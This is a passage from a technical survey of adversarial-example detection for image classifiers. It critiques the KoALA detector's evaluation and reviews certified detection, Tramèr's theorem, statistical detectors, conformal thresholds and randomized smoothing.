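On ResNet, the KL and L0-count pair is clearly the best, and Li and Shoukry conclude that the two measures complement each other. The last row casts doubt on this explanation. Recall falls from 0.81 to 0.55 when the cosine head is added to the pair, but with a fixed encoder and fixed attacked images, adding a third head to the agreement rule could not lower recall. It could only turn acceptances into rejections, and rejecting an attacked image always counts as a success. The drop must therefore come from the different fine-tuning, or from attacks that worked better on the resulting encoder.

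The accuracies under attack show the same pattern. Under PGD at 2/255, the ResNet encoder fine-tuned for KL and L0-count was 57.3% accurate. With the cosine loss added, it was 44.7% accurate, slightly below the undefended network. Li and Shoukry suggest that cosine similarity aligns the angles of the embeddings, which conflicts with aligning them feature by feature. That may be right, but it concerns how the encoder is trained. Finding out whether the two heads catch different attacks would require testing both on the same encoder and the same attacked images.

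On CLIP, the combination of all three heads has the highest recall in the table. Li and Shoukry attribute this to the encoder's very low accuracy under attack, which leaves the heads' predictions close to random. With many classes, such predictions seldom agree. They warn that a high detection rate of this kind comes from broken classification and doesn't indicate a robust model.

The abstract of the revised paper nonetheless gives a CLIP recall of 0.94, which belongs to this combination. KoALA+ has a recall of 0.88 on CLIP. The paper also lists an F1 score of 0.87 for KoALA+, but its precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.88 give an F1 of 0.79.

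The revised paper adds a comparison with two older detectors: Feature Squeezing, which looks for predictions that change when the image is simplified, and MagNet, which uses autoencoders. The comparison is only meaningful if all the detectors are scored the same way. KoALA's rule counts an attacked image as a success if it is unflagged but still classified correctly, while the usual rule counts it as a miss. This difference alone accounts for the 26-point gap between KoALA+'s detection rate and its recall on CIFAR-10.

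### How strong the attacks were

All of these results depend on how strong the attacks were, and the undefended network's accuracy is one way to check that. Li and Shoukry report that their ordinary ResNet-18 kept 45.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, which is surprisingly high for a network with no defence.

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained a similar network, PreActResNet-18, to almost the same clean accuracy. Its accuracy was far lower under PGD with only ten steps.

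| Undefended network on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 of Li and Shoukry, PGD | 95.2% | – | 45.5% | 33.1% |
| ResNet-18 of Li and Shoukry, AutoAttack | 95.2% | – | 45.5% | 32.0% |
| PreActResNet-18 of Wei and colleagues, ten-step PGD | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | – |

A follow-up by some of the same researchers agrees. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found 37.9% under PGD at 1/255, half of KoALA's smaller budget. Their AutoAttack figure for the same network is 31.7%. (They label its budget as l-infinity 1/255 in one place and l2 32/255 in another, but in l2 length both are at most half of what 2/255 allows.)

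Training choices affect robustness, but they are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap at 2/255. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent, accuracy at 1/255 fell from 37.9% to 17.4%. But even the most robust network that Wei and colleagues trained without attacked images, using a method that seeks flat minima of the loss, had only 15.6% accuracy at 2/255. The attacks on KoALA's ResNet were therefore probably much weaker than the budget allowed.

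There are other signs of this:

- **AutoAttack is sometimes weaker than PGD.** At 4/255, the ResNet encoder fine-tuned for L0-count and cosine kept 35.9% under AutoAttack and 32.2% under PGD. AutoAttack combines several attacks, so it normally leaves less accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for example, an adversarially trained network kept 51.3% under 50-step PGD at 8/255, but 42.4% under AutoAttack.
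- **A larger budget hardly helps the attacker.** For the KL and L0-count encoder, doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy under PGD only from 57.3% to 54.6%. An encoder that has seen only clean images should lose much more. A curve this flat suggests that the attack had trouble finding useful gradients.
- **One attack improved accuracy.** In the first version of the paper, CLIP fine-tuned with the KL loss alone labelled 57.7% of clean images correctly, and 60.0% of images under PGD at 2/255. The other two attacks left it with 26% at most.

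All three attacks reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy from 57.9% to below 0.4%, so the code was presumably capable of strong attacks and the problem is limited to particular models. This matters because Li and Shoukry tested the theorem with PGD, which was the weakest of the three attacks on several of the fine-tuned CLIP encoders, including the one for KL and L0-count.

The attacks' objective is also unclear. Li and Shoukry name the attack's loss for two of their figures but not for the tables of results. An attack on the original classifier's output layer is optimised only to change that layer's label, so it may fail to bring the KL head and the L0-count head to the same wrong label simply because its loss doesn't include that goal. An attacker could target both heads by using the smoothed count or by copying the embedding of a rival-class image.

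*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, re-tested published defences and compared the results with the accuracies originally reported. The accuracy of one ResNet-50 trained for l2 robustness went from 70.1% to 69.2%, so a stronger attack can leave the result of a sound evaluation almost unchanged. The paper's PGD baseline used 100 iterations and five restarts. KoALA needs a similar re-test with an attack aimed at both heads, and until then its recall is best read as an upper bound.

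Even taken at face value, KoALA's results show that the basic pair does about as well as a robust classifier with no detector. A PreActResNet-18 that Wei and colleagues adversarially trained at 2/255 labelled 92.8% of clean images correctly and 79.6% under ten-step PGD. KoALA's scoring would give it a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.94 and 0.81 for the KL and L0-count pair. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a larger network reached 89.0% accuracy on clean images and 76.1% under AutoAttack at the same budget. KoALA takes less computation to train, because it needs no attacked images, and KoALA+ has a higher recall than either classifier. But the two classifiers were tested with attacks aimed at the labels they actually output.

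## Guaranteed detection compared with guaranteed classification

When an input has been attacked, a classifier must still give the true label, while a detector may also reject the input. Tramèr proved that this option gives detection only a limited advantage, because a detector robust at a budget of ε can be used to build a classifier robust at ε/2.

### Building a classifier from a detector

Tramèr's classifier handles a received input as follows:

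1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of the received one for an input that the detector accepts, and output that label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean input x, meaning it gives x the true label and gives every input within ε of x either the true label or a rejection. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the perturbed input, its label is correct. If the detector rejects it, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different accepted input, but by the triangle inequality that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also correct.

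The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least one minus the detector's robust risk with detection at ε. For KoALA, step 2 means searching for a nearby image on which the two heads agree.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who gets 110 knows that at least one bit flipped. If at most one bit can flip, the message must have been 111, but if two can flip, it could also have been 000. This code therefore detects up to two errors but corrects only one. In the theorem, clean inputs correspond to valid messages and the perturbation corresponds to the flipped bits.

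The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. For a neural network, the search is a non-convex problem with 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 picture, and finding an accepted input may be intractable. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, so its errors come from failing to generalise to new ones. If he is right, a hugely robust classifier would be surprising even if it were very slow, and so would the detector that implies it. This argument rests on current evidence, and nobody has shown that unlimited computation at test time can't help on natural images. For some artificial tasks, it provably does.

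### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors, adding up each one's false alarm rate, share of missed attacks and error on clean inputs. This sum overstates the risk, because one input can count more than once. Even so, the results for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier much more robust than the state of the art at half the perturbation budget.

The results for NIC, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a network's activations, implied a classifier with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, when the best known classifier had 85%. Another detector's results implied 75% accuracy at an l2 budget of 1.45, when the best known classifier had 30%. A third detector had good reported results on MNIST at an l2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often substitute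 a real digit of the wrong class.

Most of these detectors had faced only fixed attacks that made no attempt to evade them. Stronger attacks later broke a number of them.

### The classifier that KoALA implies

KoALA's ResNet pair accepted a wrong label on 1,114 of 5,000 images attacked at 4/255 and failed on 260 clean images. Even if no image is in both groups, the failures total 27.5%, so the measured robustness with detection is at least 72.5%. If that bound held against every attack, Tramèr's construction would give a classifier with at least 72.5% accuracy at 2/255.

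That number isn't surprising. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison already had 85% at 2/255, and the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues keeps 74% at 8/255, four times the budget. (All of these figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.)

The results for KoALA+ look stronger. At 2/255, its precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.97 imply a classifier with about 93% accuracy at 1/255, which is about what the robust network of Wei and colleagues scores with no attack (92.8%). But the precision is doubtful, because it corresponds to about 200 failures on clean images, while the precision of 0.88 at 4/255 corresponds to about 640. The two counts should be the same, since a larger attack budget can't change how a detector treats clean images. The clean accuracy of 87% that Li and Shoukry report for KoALA+ fits the larger count. With 13% clean failures,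 the implied accuracies are 84% at 1/255 and 81% at 2/255, which known classifiers can match.

KoALA's 72.5% would be surprising because of how KoALA is trained. The classifiers with comparable accuracy were trained on attacked images, while KoALA trains only on clean ones, and Wei and colleagues reached no more than 15.6% at 2/255 that way. If KoALA's results held up against strong attacks, a long search with a cleanly trained encoder would come close to adversarial training. Together with the signs that the attacks on KoALA were weak, this is a good reason to doubt the 72.5%, even though it passes Tramèr's check.

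The search could also be used to test the detector. It would start from an attacked picture that KoALA rejects, at most 2/255 from the original, and look within another 2/255 for a picture that KoALA accepts. If the accepted label is wrong, that picture is an undetected attack within 4/255 of the original, and an attacker can run the search as easily as a defender can.

### From a classifier back to a detector

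Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects every input with a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it and accepts the rest. This applies the half-budget check of Leino and colleagues to detection. By the same midpoint argument, when the detector accepts an input within ε of a robustly classified one, its label is correct.

Turning a detector into a classifier loses no clean accuracy, but turning a classifier into a detector lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the resulting detector rejects every clean input that is too close to a decision boundary.

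This detector is practical with a certified classifier, since a verifier can do the check. AD-CERT, for example, certifies 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, so the resulting detector handles at least 65.1% of images robustly at 4/255, whatever the attack. KoALA's measured figure at that budget is only about seven percentage points higher and comes from a single attack. KoALA does far better on clean images, failing on 5% according to the same counts, compared with about 35% for the certified detector. The certified detector would also have to run a verifier on every input.

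Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, had already analysed a more general version of this rule, which rejects every input within a distance γ of a decision boundary. Write F(r) for the share of clean inputs that the classifier either mislabels or labels correctly with a boundary less than r away. They proved that

- the detector rejects or mislabels a share F(γ) of clean inputs, and
- an undetected attack within ε exists for at most a share F(ε − γ) of them.

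Setting γ = ε/2 makes the two shares equal and gives Tramèr's converse. Other values trade false alarms against missed attacks. AD-CERT's network has a clean error of 20.8% and fails to certify 34.9% of images at 2/255. For attacks of up to 2/255, the two extreme settings give:

| Rejection rule | Clean images rejected or mislabelled | Images open to an undetected attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never reject | 20.8% | At most 34.9% |
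| Reject unless certified at 2/255 | 34.9% | At most 20.8% |

The detector can thus make one kind of failure rarer by making the other more common, but making both rarer requires a more robust classifier. Laidlaw and Feizi approximated the distance to the boundary by attacking each received input, which gives no certificate. They also trained a network to learn which inputs to reject, and it made fewer errors of both kinds against the six attacks they tried.

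### Networks with reject classes

Some certified networks have an extra output class for rejection and learn when to use it. A certificate then has to show that, for every input in the ball and every wrong label, either the true label or the reject class scores at least as high as the wrong label. The verifier can prove this by mixing the true label's margin over the wrong label with the reject class's margin over it, as it can for a pair of heads.

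*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several reject classes. In its example, clean data clusters around 0 on a line and attacks cluster around −10 and 10. A linear classifier with one reject class can cut off only one side, which leaves an error of about 34%. With two reject classes, the error falls below 10%.

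During training, reject classes often learn to detect the same attacks. On CIFAR-10, a small network with ten reject classes did worse than one with a single reject class. Baharlouei and colleagues fixed this by penalizing reject classes that contribute too little to the mixtures.

The table compares verified errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The verified error is the share of images for which the verifier couldn't rule out an accepted wrong label. The last three rows add newer networks that have no reject class.

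| Network | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Interval training, as reported in 2018 | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| One reject class | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| Several reject classes, interval bounds | 56.72% | 61.45% |
| The same network, β-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% |
| Interval training, recent figure | 51.5% | 64.7% |
| AD-CERT | 46.3% | 64.2% |
| SortNet | 45.2% | 59.6% |

Using several reject classes instead of one lowered the verified error by about two points. Switching to β-CROWN, a tighter verifier, lowered it by another four on the same network. Better interval training now nearly matches the network with one reject class. With generated training images, SortNet's verified error falls to 58.2%, less than a point above the best reject-class result. Trained without those images, SortNet also mislabels far fewer clean images than the reject-class networks mislabel or reject.

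The measure also favours the reject-class networks, because a clean image that the network rejects can still count as verified. At 16/255, the network with several reject classes has a verified error of 62.81%, below its clean error of 66.25%, which would be impossible if rejecting a clean image counted as a failure. Under Tramèr's measure, this network is robust on at most 33.75% of images.

SortNet does better with the half-budget check. It certifies 40.4% of images at 8/255, so the detector built from it robustly handles at least 40.4% at 16/255. A network with a reject class can in principle learn a more useful rejection region than this simple rule provides, but the 2023 networks had not done so at this budget.

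Baharlouei and colleagues report that a PGD attack at 8/255 succeeded on 60.29% of images against their method. This conflicts with their verified error of 57.55%, which is an upper bound on the success rate of any attack within the budget. The two results may come from different networks, since the clean error in the attack test (56.44%) differs slightly from that in the verified result, or the attack count may include images that the network rejected.

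### Detecting inputs near the decision boundary

The detector of Zhang and colleagues works with ordinary pretrained classifiers and relies on the fact that a successful attack with a limited budget can't get far past the decision boundary. Let q be the lead of the top score over the runner-up. A clean input x has a lead of q(x) for its correct label y, and the attacked input x̂ has a lead of q(x̂) for a wrong label j. Between x and x̂, the score of y minus the score of j goes from at least q(x) to at most −q(x̂), so it falls by at least q(x) + q(x̂). If the network has an l2 Lipschitz constant of L, this difference can change by at most √2·L·ε. Therefore

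$$q(\hat x)\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon-q(x).$$

For example, with L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.42 − q(x). If the correct label's lead on the clean input, q(x), is 0.3, a wrong label can lead by at most 0.12 on the attacked input, because the attacker has to use most of the budget to cancel the correct label's lead.

If L is a true Lipschitz constant, the detector is guaranteed to catch every successful attack within the budget ε. The detector has no access to q(x), but a lead is never negative, so a successful attack within the budget can have a lead of at most √2·L·ε. The detector rejects every input with a lead at or below this threshold.

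This rule is the same as rejecting every input whose certified radius is no larger than the budget, so the two rules should reject the same images. On SortNet at ε = 0.3, however, Zhang and colleagues report 31.5% false alarms for their rule and 59.0% for the certified-radius rule. A possible explanation is that SortNet limits how far each score moves under l-infinity changes, so the difference between two scores can change by 2ε instead of √2·ε. If Zhang and colleagues used the smaller factor, their false alarm rate was lower because that factor was too small to support the guarantee.

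**With an estimated constant**, the guarantee is much weaker. The simpler of their two practical detectors runs a short attack on the received input z and finds a point z′ within ε of it. It then estimates the constant from how much the lead of z's label dropped:

$$L'=\frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon},\qquad \text{reject if}\quad q(z)+q(z')\le\sqrt2\,L'\varepsilon.$$

Here q(z′) is the score at z′ of the label assigned to z, minus the highest score of any other label. Substituting L′ into the test leaves only q(z′) ≤ 0, so the detector rejects z exactly when its own attack finds a z′ where another label scores at least as high. This is Laidlaw and Feizi's attack-based rule with γ set to the full budget. It detects successful attacks because the clean original is within ε of the attacked input and has a different label. A ten-step search might miss some attacks that a perfect search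 would detect.

The other detector also moves from z to a nearby point where the network is more confident in z's label. An attacked input should be relatively far from such a point.

On a standard CIFAR-10 network, 62–82% of attacks are certified, meaning that L′ is at least as large as the constant required by the pair of clean and attacked images. Checking this requires the clean image, which is not available for an input received in use. Each certificate also covers only one attack, while a certified classifier's guarantee covers every perturbation of an image.

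The share also depends heavily on the attack. When the attacker maximised the wrong label's lead, the share fell to between 3% and 30.5%, although both detectors still rejected every successful attack. A more thorough search for L′ raised it back to at least 67.5%, but also raised the false alarm rate in the standard tests by up to 7.3 percentage points.

False alarms are the main drawback. At an l2 budget of 0.5, the detector that uses high-confidence points rejected 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. After the classifier was adversarially trained, the detector rejected 32.2% and still caught 99.6% of attacks. The simpler detector's false alarm rate, which is the share of clean images whose label the detector's own attack can change, fell from 92.7% to 29.8%. Adversarial training reduced false alarms by making the classifier itself more robust, as Laidlaw and Feizi's formula would predict.

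These results cover l2 attacks. In a small l-infinity test at 2/255 on the standard network, the detector caught every attack but rejected 90.5% of clean images. An l2 budget of 0.5 includes every l-infinity change of 2/255, so the adversarially trained version looks like a better way to cover those changes.

### A certified pair against image patches

One detector built from two classifiers does have a working certificate, but for a different kind of attack. A patch attacker can change the pixels in one region of a picture as much as they like and can't touch the rest, as with a sticker on a road sign. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, cross-check two defences against such attacks:

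- **Masking.** The defence covers parts of the picture with masks, two at a time, and every possible patch fits entirely under at least one mask. If the network gives the same label to every masked version of the clean picture, the defence can recover that label from any patched version. Once a mask hides the patch, the rest of the picture is unchanged.
- **Voting.** The network labels many small pieces of the picture, and the most common label wins. If a patch can overlap at most two pieces, it can move at most two votes, so a 5–0 win can shrink to 3–2 but not turn into a loss.

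The basic version outputs the masking defence's label and issues a warning if the voting defence disagrees. If the two agree on the clean image and at least one is certified on it, no patch can change the output without triggering a warning. This is the simple method of Jonas and Evans.

The full version can certify pictures on which neither defence is robust. For each defence, it lists every combination of patch position and wrong label that it can't rule out. Suppose a patch in the top left corner might make the masking defence output "cat" and the voting defence output "dog", while a patch in the bottom right might make only the voting defence output "cat". No combination is on both lists, so the picture gets a joint certificate, which guarantees that no patch can make both defences output the same wrong label without a warning.

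The lists are manageable because the number of patch positions and labels is limited and most of the image stays intact. An l-infinity attacker can change every pixel slightly, so no mask covers the attack and every vote could be affected. The comparison of lists still carries over to KoALA. A verifier could list the wrong labels it can't rule out for the KL head, then do the same for the L0-count head. If no label is on both lists, the pair has a joint certificate. This would certify fewer inputs than mixing the margins, but each head could use its own verification method.

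Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to patches, because patch size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Two small patches at opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch can make. So the factor of two between detection and classification may not hold for patches, and detecting them could be much easier than recovering the right label.

CrossCert also offers a guarantee about false alarms. If both defences have certificates and agree on the clean picture, no patch can change the label or trigger a warning. Zhou and colleagues call such pictures "certifiably unwavering". With a vision transformer, these made up as much as 78.75% of CIFAR-10, 52.50% of CIFAR-100 and 44.68% of ImageNet. Of the three properties of a pair, this is the one where both heads stay correct. Unlike a certificate against joint fooling, it protects against an attacker who only wants the system to stop working.

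CTT, a detector from 2020, was an earlier attempt to limit false alarms. Zhang and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing that it won't flag clean inputs while allowing it to miss attacks. In their tests on CIFAR-10, at an l2 budget of 0.01, it caught at most 24.3% of PGD attacks, and its measured false alarm rate was 3.0% or 6.4%, depending on the threshold. A guarantee is less necessary for clean inputs, because a defender can estimate their false alarm rate from a sample. Such an estimate doesn't cover altered inputs chosen by an attacker, so only a worst-case guarantee such as CrossCert's can rule out alarms that the attacker causes on purpose.

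## Statistical detectors and guarantees that hold with high probability

A statistical detector computes a score that tends to be higher for attacked inputs than for clean ones. The defender measures the score on a set of clean inputs, sets a threshold that few of them exceed, and rejects every later input that scores above it. This requires no proof about the classifier, so it works with networks of any size. The threshold can come with a guarantee that covers clean inputs but not attacks.

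### Four kinds of score

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares a network's prediction for a picture with its prediction for a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or smoother transitions between pixels. The score is the l1 distance between the two lists of class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. If the network gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.3, 0.7) for the copy, the score is 1.2. With several simplified copies, the detector uses the largest distance.

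Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images in one group scored above it, then tested the detector on other images.

| Dataset | Successful attacks caught | Clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These averages cover attacks with very different detection rates. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attacks but only 21% of those from FGSM, which takes a single gradient step.

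*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, on clean pictures only. It should reconstruct unfamiliar pictures badly, so one detection score is the distance between a picture and its reconstruction. Another score compares the classifier's outputs for the picture and its reconstruction. Reconstruction can undo a small perturbation, so if no score exceeds its threshold, the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original.

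On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen used three thresholds that rejected at most 0.5%, 1% and 1% of clean validation pictures. Clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. False alarms can account for about 2.5 points of this loss, and the rest presumably comes from reconstructions that the classifier mislabels. Across ten attacks, MagNet rejected or correctly labelled between 76% and 100% of the attacked pictures. Like KoALA's recall, this figure includes correctly labelled pictures, so it is not a detection rate.

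Xu and colleagues compared MagNet and Feature Squeezing at equal false alarm rates. On MNIST, at a false alarm rate of 0.40%, MagNet caught 95.6% of successful attacks and Feature Squeezing caught 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, at a rate of 1.28%, MagNet caught 50.5% and Feature Squeezing caught 61.9%.

A third kind of score measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class mean. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which clean embeddings vary little:

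$$D(p)=\min_c\,(p-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(p-\mu_c).$$

Here p is the embedding, μ_c is the mean of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings around their class means. For example, if two features vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, a displacement of 2 in the first feature adds 1 to the distance, while the same displacement in the second adds 16.

KoALA's CIFAR-10 prototypes are also class means, but its heads only determine which class is nearest. An embedding can move far from every class mean without changing the nearest one, and the Mahalanobis score detects such a move. The score doesn't detect an attacker who copies the embedding of an ordinary picture from another class. Lee and colleagues add up scores from several layers, so an attacker would have to imitate the other class at all of them.

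Lee and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a random attacked picture gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so a useless score has an AUROC of 50%. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 95.8% against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 91.6% against DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. They chose the weight of each layer using examples of the attack they were testing. When they learned the weights from FGSM alone, the AUROC for DeepFool fell to 78.1%.

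The 95.8% is an AUROC, not a detection rate, although the paper's introduction describes it as the share of attacks caught at a 5% false alarm rate. If clean and attacked scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch only 79% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

A two-sample test scores a batch of inputs instead of a single one. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tested whether a batch came from the same distribution as clean data. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between a function's average values on the two groups, taken over a family of smooth functions. Fifty attacked inputs were usually enough for all 200 repetitions of the test to detect the attack, while about 95% of clean batches passed. The test can't identify which inputs in a batch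 are attacks.

### Recent detectors

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that MMD mostly detects shifts in the average and misses changes in spread. It adds two statistics and combines them. The first, variance discrepancy, compares the spread of the batch's features with that of clean data. The second adds random noise to each picture and compares how much its features vary in response.

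The table shows how often each test flagged a batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images when some had been attacked with PGD at 4/255. SAMMD is an earlier test based on MMD.

| Attacked pictures in the batch | USAD | Variance discrepancy alone | SAMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 20 | 90% | 99.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 78% | 5% |
| 0 | 3.8% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

USAD also flagged every batch of ten attacked pictures, while SAMMD flagged 29% of them. Against attacks designed to evade it, USAD flagged 82% of batches of ten and all batches of thirty. But an attacker who sends one altered picture among many ordinary ones is likely to go unnoticed. When ten of 50 pictures were attacked, the test performed worse with the noise-based statistic added than with variance discrepancy alone.

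*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, ECCV 2026) presents A⁴D, a detector for single pictures. A⁴D compares a picture with ten descriptions of damage, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels", whereas KoALA's CLIP version compares it with class names.

For each of 200 clean pictures, the method computes the ten similarities and puts them on a common scale. It then finds the weighted sum of the ten that varies most across these pictures (the first principal component) and uses that sum to score new pictures. The detector needs no access to the classifier it protects and takes about 0.009 seconds per picture.

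The table shows AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet for attacks on three classifiers. PGD and AutoAttack had an l-infinity budget of 8/255, while the other two attacks look for the smallest change that works.

| Classifier under attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.7% | 99.8% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 98.2% | 98.4% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.4% | 97.9% | 62.8% | 63.5% |

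Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the perturbations. PGD and AutoAttack produce perturbations that resemble random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive, while those from the other attacks follow edges already in the image. The paper reports no threshold or false alarm rate. If the scores for clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 78% would catch only 29% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

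They used attacked pictures to design the method, although they describe it as attack-agnostic. They made their choice of prompts based on how well the prompts performed on a validation set, where the obvious phrase "A noisy image" hardly separated clean from attacked pictures. They also chose the principal component over simpler ways of combining the similarities because it separated attacked validation pictures best. For DeiT-Small, the validation results are identical to the main results, so they may have used the same pictures for both.

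Zhang and colleagues describe two other designs. PASA adds noise to an input and measures how much the network's prediction and its reliance on particular pixels change. A²D measures how large a change to the input is needed to alter the label, since attacked inputs tend to lie near a decision boundary. On a vision transformer, at an l2 budget of 0.1, A²D detected 89.5% of attacks with 11.2% false alarms, while Zhang and colleagues' own Lipschitz-margin detector detected 100% with 3.6% false alarms.

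### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold turns any score into a detector with a limited false alarm rate. The argument is standard, and the numbers below are an original example.

Sort the scores of n clean calibration inputs from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a rate α, set the threshold at the k-th score, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The detector rejects an input only if its score is above this threshold. If a new clean input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The detector rejects it only if it ranks above place k, so

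$$\Pr(\text{a clean input is rejected})\;\le\;\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha .$$

With 200 calibration pictures and α = 5%, k is 191, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 10/201 ≈ 4.98%. Letting 5% of the calibration pictures exceed the threshold, as Xu and colleagues do, would give 11/201 ≈ 5.5%, which is slightly too high to guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

The 4.98% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 200 pictures, the long-run rate for a single threshold has a 95% chance of lying between about 2.4% and 8.4%. A larger calibration set narrows this range. Feature Squeezing's ImageNet threshold came from about 450 clean pictures and gave 8.3% false alarms instead of 5%, which is somewhat more than sampling error would usually produce.

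The permutation test in USAD applies the same idea to batches. It pools the batch with the clean reference pictures, reshuffles them many times, and recomputes the statistic for each new split. If the batch is clean, the original split is no more likely than any other to rank in the top 5%.

Both guarantees rely on new clean data resembling the old. A different camera or darker weather can raise the scores of unaltered pictures, and Zhou, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their test may flag such harmless shifts.

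Neither guarantee implies that the detector will catch any attacks. Even a random score chosen independently of the picture satisfies the conformal bound. At α = 5%, it rejects about 5% of both clean and attacked pictures. Rejecting a larger share of attacked pictures requires a score that separates them from clean ones, which the conformal bound doesn't guarantee.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and outputs the most common label. According to Zhang and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues introduced this Gaussian version in 2019 and derived the strongest known l2 radius for it.

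Suppose the network gives the label y to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with a noise level of σ per pixel value. Moving the input by a distance r moves the centre of the noise by the same distance. The share labelled y falls most if the noisy copies with this label all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. In that worst case, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share stays above one half, and the vote unchanged, as long as r is less than

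$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The defender can't compute p exactly but can estimate it from a sample. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies "dog". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 97.6%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.976) ≈ 1.98, the certified l2 radius is 0.25 × 1.98 ≈ 0.49.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the noise made the estimate too high. The attacker cannot control this noise if the defender draws it after receiving the input. But an attacker can submit many inputs. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false certificate among 1,000 is 63%.

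The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that the vote's quality is limited by the network's performance on noisy inputs. Each input needs hundreds or thousands of passes through the network.

### Why the l-infinity radius shrinks with image size

An l2 radius of R covers an l-infinity budget of R/√d for a picture with d pixel values, as with the l2 certificates of Lipschitz-constrained networks. The radius of 0.49 covers an l-infinity budget of 2.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture, but only about 0.32/255 on a 224 × 224 colour picture.

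Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ along any single direction, however many pixels the image has. The attacker's small changes to the pixels all add up along one direction. The same l-infinity budget therefore moves a larger image further relative to the spread of the noise in that direction.

More noise increases the certified radius but makes the image harder to classify. With the same vote share, certifying an l-infinity radius of 8/255 would require σ ≈ 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and σ ≈ 6.2 on a 224 × 224 image, where pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues report that converting l2 radii in this way can achieve state-of-the-art l-infinity certificates, which suggests that the loss is not just due to a crude conversion.

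### Smoothing a pair of heads

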